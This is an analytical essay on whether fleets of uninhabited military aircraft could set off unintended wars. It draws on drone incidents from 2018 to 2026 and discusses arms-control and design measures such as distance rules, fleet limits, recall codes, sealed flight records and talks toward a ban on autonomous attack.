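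Hours before the shooting, Russia's foreign intelligence service had accused Latvia of planning to let Ukraine launch drones from Latvian territory. The service gave no evidence and threatened retribution, according to Defense News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026). Latvia denied the claim. If Ukraine was right about the jamming, Russia had diverted the drones and then used them to threaten the countries they strayed into. In a confrontation between two opposing fleets, by contrast, each side would know who owned most of the aircraft around it.

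In August NATO jets shot down a drone over Latvia. Gulf News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace* reports that authorities warned residents shortly before 4 a.m. and lifted the alert about an hour later, after the interception. In September Italian jets destroyed a drone over Lithuania, five kilometres from a hydroelectric plant, and soldiers found explosives in the wreckage. The defence minister said that only its flight path would show whether it was Russian or a defensive drone from another country, according to Bloomberg's *Nato jets shoot down drone that entered Lithuanian airspace from Belarus* (2026).

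The jets fired before anyone knew whose aircraft it was. This was reasonable so close to a power plant, and commanders would surely have looked longer at an aircraft that might have had people aboard. In Schelling's terms, they could accept weaker evidence because a mistaken shot would do so little harm. The same logic would make a mistaken first shot more likely between two uninhabited fleets, where it could do far more harm.

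Fighters do not always shoot at the drones they follow. On 11 November they took off to follow an unidentified drone that crossed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone* mentions no report that anyone destroyed it. On 27 November Latvia launched an interceptor drone when another unidentified drone briefly crossed its border, according to Vesti.bg's *Латвия и Естония издадоха предупреждения за въздушна заплаха заради дронове*. Latvia was not at war when it used one uninhabited aircraft against another, but the intruder was alone and there is no sign that it could have fired back.

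The war with Iran is less useful evidence of whether drones can start a war, because drone attacks between states already at war cannot show this. The war began with American and Israeli strikes, which *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of how language models interpreted the conflict, dates to 28 February 2026. Drone attacks can still cause confusion during a war, as when a Kuwaiti pilot apparently shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian drone attack.

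### Milder responses to lost machines

The American responses of 2019 and 2023 fit the view that governments react less strongly to the loss of a machine. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy officer, argues in War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* that states could threaten and even destroy each other's uninhabited systems, then step back more easily because nobody had died. The Diplomat likewise predicts that drones will cause fewer escalation problems than other weapons. Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which officers advised no military strikes after losing a drone, also support this view.

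CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* had reached a similar conclusion in 2018. For the study, CSIS discussed four hypothetical incidents with current and former American officials and operators. Most participants first said they would respond the same way to an attack on an inhabited or an uninhabited aircraft. As they discussed the details, they generally agreed that an uninhabited aircraft sent a less provocative signal. This change suggests that official policy, which treats both as military aircraft, is a poor guide to what people would do.

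The real cases are too few to measure the effect. Only the Global Hawk and the Reaper were reusable aircraft that their owner wanted back. Even if half of all such losses led to a deadly reprisal, there would be a one in four chance of seeing none after two losses. The United States also owned both aircraft and could easily afford to lose them.

A confrontation in February 2018 that began with a single drone shows the main limit of the restraint argument. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and that Israel described as armed, then bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the eight returning Israeli jets, the first Israeli combat aircraft lost in decades. Its two pilots survived, and Israel attacked another 12 targets.

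Israel escalated because a drone had entered its airspace, and India escalated in May 2025 after it reported waves of drone attacks. Neither was responding to the loss of its own drones. Governments seem to be more patient when the aircraft they lose have no crew, but the lack of a crew doesn't reassure the people an aircraft might bomb. In a confrontation between two fleets, each government would both own such aircraft and be threatened by them. It might tolerate losing several jets and still attack because it feared what the other side's jets were about to do.

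### More flights, closer approaches and more shooting

Restraint after a loss can also make the next encounter more likely. In *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (2018), Woodhams and Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research warned that governments may use force more readily if they think armed drones make it less risky. They added that other states often cannot tell whether a drone is armed and may assume that it is. A government might also send a drone to show that it wants to limit the risk, while its opponent sees only a new intrusion.

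American flying hours support part of this argument. CSIS found that surveillance aircraft flew about nine times as many hours in 2016 as in 2002, while the hours flown by crewed surveillance aircraft hardly changed, so drones mostly added flights instead of replacing crewed ones. But much of this growth came from counterterrorism, so it does not show that flights near hostile states grew at the same rate.

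Participants in the CSIS study also thought naval commanders would be more likely to shoot at an approaching aircraft if it had no crew. One reason is that a fighter can sometimes make another pilot turn away by flying close, but a drone's operator is in no danger and may not see the warning. That leaves the commander few options short of firing. Something similar happened in the Black Sea encounter, where half an hour of close passes and dumped fuel did not make the Reaper leave, and the harassment ended in a collision.

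The Global Hawk incident supports both readings, because if the Iranian account of the P-8 is correct, the lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot and the United States less willing to strike back. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, insisted that nobody had given Iran a "hunting license". Later attacks on American drones would not prove that the cancelled strike had encouraged them, since tensions with Iran had other causes and more flights also give an opponent more targets.

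News reports make shoot-downs look more typical than they are, because they rarely cover a patrol that meets a foreign fighter and flies home. Without a count of those uneventful encounters, nobody can work out how often an encounter leads to a shot, or whether that rate is higher for uninhabited aircraft. Some serious errors also end without violence. In December 2017 an unarmed Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China after its operators lost control of it. China protested that India had invaded its airspace, and diplomats resolved the matter.

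### Distance from the fleet scenario

None of these confrontations combined the features that worry Altmann and Sauer.

| Confrontation | Numbers | Automation in public accounts | Uninhabited patrols watching each other | Time between event and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2019 | One drone | None described | No | About a day before the cancelled reprisal |
| Black Sea, 2023 | One drone, two fighters | None described | No | At least half an hour of harassment |
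| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Dozens, perhaps hundreds | Drones that detect radars, guns linked to radar networks | No | Hours between rounds |
| Poland, 2025 | About 20 drones | None described | No | Part of one night |
| Baltic states, 2026 | Usually one drone | None described | No | About an hour in Latvia in August |

Time pressure depends on the threat an aircraft poses as well as on its distance. The Global Hawk flew 34 kilometres from Iran by the American account, close to the 30 kilometres in the earlier example, and the Su-27 touched the Reaper. In both cases people could take their time because the drone posed no immediate threat to them. Two patrols at the same distance would be under far more time pressure if each carried missiles that could destroy the other.

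The exchange between India and Pakistan came nearest to a clash between fleets of uninhabited aircraft. It involved large numbers of drones, attacks on the sensors that each side needed for warning, and a feedback loop in which each government believed it was responding to the other. But the drones attacked targets on the ground, not each other, and people could consult between rounds. The exchange still escalated from drones to ballistic missiles in three nights. This gives reason to doubt that slowing machines to human speed would be enough to stop an escalation, although the extra hours did give American diplomats time to step in.

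The next crisis between India and Pakistan could involve loyal wingmen, uninhabited aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. Pakistan's air force is working on them, according to an analyst quoted in the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict*. In May 2025 the crewed jets stayed on their own side of the border, but a commander might be more willing to send uninhabited ones across.

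## Agreements and design limits meant to lower the danger

The most direct precaution is a rule about how close uninhabited aircraft may come to a rival's patrols and how they must behave when nearby. Rivals have agreed on such rules before and have kept many of them. Limits on fleet size, on what the software may do and on attacks without a human decision are harder to agree on or to check.

### Distance and conduct

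During the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other at close range, practised attacks on each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement to stop this. It requires ships to keep well clear of the other side's formations, to announce manoeuvres with agreed signals, and not to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. Pilots must approach with caution and may not simulate attacks. The agreement also called for the two navies to meet every year to review how the rules were working.

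The ban on simulated attacks matters most for crisis instability. Pointing a gun at a passing ship or switching a jet's radar to missile guidance leaves the other side unsure whether a shot will follow. If both sides avoid such acts in ordinary times, fewer harmless encounters look like attacks.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) credits the agreement with reducing the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, but notes that Soviet warships still deliberately "shouldered" American ones in the 1980s. Horowitz describes its effect on the risk of accidental conflict as mild. The effect is hard to measure because relations also improved in the early 1970s for other reasons.

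The 1972 text defines aircraft as manned ones, so read literally, it excludes uninhabited aircraft. The two governments could delete the word "manned", but they would also have to rewrite rules that rely on a pilot to judge what caution means, because a program needs a specific distance and speed. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) similarly argues that people can follow a crisis instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system will apply its programmed rules even when they no longer make sense. Software could probably obey some rules more consistently than a tired or angry pilot, though, such as never coming within 50 kilometres of a foreign patrol.

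In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement, on the prevention of dangerous military activities. It covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, disruptive behaviour in areas that both sides have marked for special caution, and harmful interference with command networks. Commanders who notice such an act are supposed to contact the other side over agreed channels and end it peacefully. For uninhabited fleets, special caution areas could keep patrols apart, and the rule on interference would discourage the jamming that cuts aircraft off from their operators. But the agreement took effect in January 1990, less than two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so its early record is weak evidence of how it would work between determined rivals.

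Aircraft can also close a gap much faster than ships can. Suppose two fleets agree to stay 100 kilometres apart instead of 30. A missile would need at least 100 seconds to cross the gap, if it had the range. But one jet flying at 300 metres per second could cut the gap back to 30 kilometres in under four minutes, and two jets flying towards each other could do so in under two. A warship at 30 knots would need about an hour and a quarter. The same rule would therefore probably achieve less between aircraft than the naval record suggests. The buffer would still give people a few minutes' warning that something was wrong before the patrols came within half a minute's missile flight of each other.

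CNAS wants the United States and China to extend their existing safety agreements to uncrewed systems, agree on standard signals and consider zones that armed uncrewed systems may not enter. It also proposes a way to announce that an aircraft is out of control. This could help if a jet like the Russian Okhotnik drifted across a tense border, but an opponent would also learn that the aircraft was helpless and, if they had been jamming it, that the jamming had worked.

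CNAS acknowledges that such agreements often fail. Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones despite a maritime safety agreement, and Beijing seems to treat military communication links as a reward for good American behaviour, although they are most useful when relations are bad. In a crisis, a government might also use the other side's violation to justify escalating. India and China had several agreements to reduce tension along their border, but their soldiers still fought deadly clashes from 2020 onwards. They fought with fists and clubs, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept them from using firearms, which would mean that limits on weapons can hold even after rules about keeping apart have failed.

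Horowitz suggests an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other about accidents, because it is otherwise hard to convince an opponent that a software failure was not deliberate. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. But governments may fear that sharing this information would expose weaknesses or help a rival improve its own software.

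The idea is still at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement is feasible. At a workshop funded by the grant, one participant guessed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for these systems than everyone combined had before.

### Numbers

A limit on the number of aircraft would reduce the damage a first salvo could do. The main precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in November 1990, partly to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack. It allowed each alliance 6,800 combat aircraft and set ceilings for tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery and attack helicopters. Inspectors visited bases to count the equipment.

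The negotiators of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe foresaw uninhabited weapons and wrote definitions that did not depend on a crew. Any fixed-wing aircraft armed and equipped to attack targets counted as a combat aircraft, so Turkey's uninhabited Kızılelma would have counted too. Because the definition had no minimum weight, an armed drone the size of a model aeroplane would have counted as much toward a country's limit as a heavy fighter. Altmann has proposed separate classes for aircraft under 100 and under 1,000 kilograms, and similar treaties for other regions.

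The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe worked well in its early years, and its members eliminated more than 50,000 weapons. They revised it in 1999 because the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, but the new version never entered into force. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after which NATO members suspended theirs. States thus accepted limits and inspections while ending one confrontation but abandoned them as a new one grew. The treaty also never applied in Asia, where American and Chinese aircraft would be most likely to meet.

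Cutting both fleets equally may do little to reduce the temptation to strike first. In the earlier salvo example, halving both fleets would also halve the number of survivors on each side, so a side that cared only about how many of its aircraft survived would still attack once it put the chance of an enemy attack at one in three. Limiting each aircraft to one missile would help more. The side that fired first would still end with 15 of its 20 aircraft, but the other side would keep ten instead of five, which would raise the threshold for attacking to one in two.

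Arming each aircraft with one missile instead of two would halve its firepower against a real raid, and ground crews could put the second missile back in a crisis. Governments could also cap the number of aircraft on patrol near a border at one time. Fewer aircraft would see and react to each manoeuvre, but the patrols would leave more gaps for an attacker.

### Limits inside the aircraft

An air force can restrict its own software without a treaty, and even without telling its opponent, but each restriction costs something in combat.

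Suppose a jet must wait ten seconds after detecting a launch before it may fire back. If it takes two seconds to detect the launch and one to release a missile, it fires 13 seconds after its opponent. A missile launched from 30 kilometres away would still be 17 seconds from the jet, but one launched from 5 kilometres would have hit it eight seconds earlier. Waiting can also put the jet at a disadvantage at longer range, because an early return shot may force the attacker to turn away while its missile still needs guidance. The trading pause of 2010 is only a partial precedent, because a single exchange imposed it on everyone trading there.

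Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack has worked well in the past, including during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But the rule also makes the system miss more real attacks, and it lets an opponent stop a jet from firing by blinding just one of its two sensors. Designers could drop the requirement whenever one sensor fails, but then jamming, or a fault that looks like jamming, would remove the protection against false alarms.

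Requiring an aircraft to retreat when it loses its link prevents it from firing while nobody controls it, and a departing jet is less alarming than one that keeps circling. But if an opponent uses jamming to send a patrol home, the owner has no aircraft watching the border and may become more nervous. The 1989 rule against harmful interference would make retreating by default less risky for the owner, as long as both sides respected it.

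Signals of peaceful intent are meant to stop an opponent from mistaking a patrol for a raid. Pilots already use a few, such as rocking their wings to tell another aircraft that it has been intercepted and should follow. An uninhabited jet could do the same or broadcast its position, but so could an attacker. A signal is more convincing if it would spoil an attack. Stealth fighters often carry small radar reflectors in peacetime so that others can see them. A patrol of stealthy uninhabited jets with reflectors would lose much of its chance of surprise and be easier to shoot down. If the patrol then flew without them, the opponent would have good reason to worry.

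A recall code lets a commander cancel permission to fire or order the aircraft home, but it fails if the message does not arrive. American nuclear bombers in the Cold War used a safer arrangement. Crews who took off on an alert flew to a set point and turned back unless they received an order to continue, so a crew whose radio failed would go home. An uninhabited jet's permission to fire could similarly expire every minute unless its operator renewed it, but a jammer could then disarm the fleet by blocking the renewals.

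In principle, missiles could also accept a recall code. A self-destruct order sent at launch over the slow satellite link, which has a 12-second control delay, would arrive 18 seconds before the end of a 30-second flight. Firing would then be reversible, which it was not in any of the historical cases. But an enemy who learned the code could destroy every missile in the air, and few commanders would accept that risk.

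### A ban on attack without a human decision

Altmann wants the law of war to require that a person decide on every release of a weapon. If two fleets obeyed this rule, nervous operators could still escalate by reacting to each other, but more slowly than automated systems would. He would exempt automatic defences that existed by 2000, such as ships' guns and air-defence missiles, where targets are simple to recognise and a person would react too late. The exemption makes the rule easier to accept, but an exempt ground battery could still respond to a mistaken launch faster than a person could intervene.

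Altmann and Sauer considered three alternatives to a ban. They thought states could too easily break a temporary halt to development, because so much of the technology is civilian, and that a voluntary code of conduct would address legal concerns but not instability. The third was an agreement among the leading powers to restrict encounters between autonomous weapons and keep them away from targets like nuclear forces, but they doubted that any capable state would accept the loss of military power. This may be too pessimistic for aircraft in peacetime, since a rule that keeps patrols 100 kilometres apart would reduce a state's military power much less than giving up the ability to fight with these aircraft.

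A ban would be very hard to verify, because no satellite or inspector outside the aircraft can see which mode its software is in. Altmann and Sauer think no state would let foreigners inspect the programs that control its weapons. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

One proposal is to check compliance after an attack rather than beforehand. Each aircraft would carry a "glass box", a secure device that records all sensor and control data passing between the aircraft and its operators. If a state suspected an illegal attack, it could ask for the record, and the accused state would give it in encrypted form to an international body. Altmann had earlier suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for this role.

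A state could seal such a record by calculating a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file. It could deposit the hash with the international body soon after each flight and keep the data secret. If the state later produced a doctored file, that file's hash would not match the deposited one. However, the hash cannot prove that the recorder received true data, or that an operator who pressed the approval button had thought about the decision.

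Records might help in the hours after a clash, though not in its first minute. A government that had fired by accident would need to convince its opponent that the shot was an accident, and a sealed record showing that a sensor had reported a launch and that nobody had ordered the shot would be better evidence than an apology. The record would have to survive the loss of the aircraft and reach the other side before leaders decided whether to retaliate. By sharing it, the government would also reveal how its sensors work, and what can fool them, to the country most likely to exploit that knowledge.

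### Why some states reject a ban

The best argument against a ban is that compliance would be hard to verify. A promise nobody can check does little to reassure a government that fears being slower than its opponent. CNAS adds that some autonomy is necessary because the United States and China would each try to cut the other's communications in a war. It also reports the argument that machines could be more accurate than people.

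CNAS expects armed forces to deploy autonomous weapons widely in the air and at sea whatever diplomats do, and believes they would abandon any self-imposed limits under the pressure of large-scale combat. It therefore prefers rules of conduct to a ban. The prediction about combat is plausible, but a rule against crisis instability has to hold only until a war begins. Two governments could require human approval on border patrols in peacetime and reserve the right to drop the requirement in war. The rule would be hardest to maintain in the last days of a crisis, when each government might suspect the other of having already dropped it.

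Similar bans succeeded where armed forces had to give up little. In 1995 states agreed to prohibit blinding lasers, which few armed forces wanted. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions restricted weapons that armies valued, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them. Since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, which suggests that states that feel threatened might also abandon a ban on autonomous aircraft.

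### Where the talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of governmental experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's seventh review conference met in Geneva in November 2026.

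The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

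About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to open formal negotiations also failed. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia for the failure, and diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Russia may well have caused most of the delay, but American opposition alone would have been enough to prevent a binding mandate under the consensus rule. Ukraine, which has more recent experience with such weapons than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

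In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution is not binding, but no single state could block it, as one can under the convention's consensus rule. Some observers now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, as happened with landmines, though the countries with the largest fleets would probably stay away.

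Even a strong agreement in 2028 might not address crisis instability between two opposing fleets. The talks concentrate on the law of war, and the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects are unpredictable. A ban on targeting people would not stop one uninhabited jet from firing at another. A ban on unpredictable weapons might, but only if governments applied it to how the two sides' programs interact.

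Other promises are narrower or less formal. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites both as signs that rivals can agree, but neither stops an air force from letting a conventionally armed jet fire by itself.

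On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue, Axios and Reuters reported. The two governments described the dialogue differently, and the next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether officials would use the channel after a clash between armed aircraft. It would be too late to stop the first missiles, but it could carry an explanation, and perhaps a sealed record, before either government decided on its next step. Its value will depend on whether both sides keep answering when relations are at their worst. China has often declined to do so on existing military lines.
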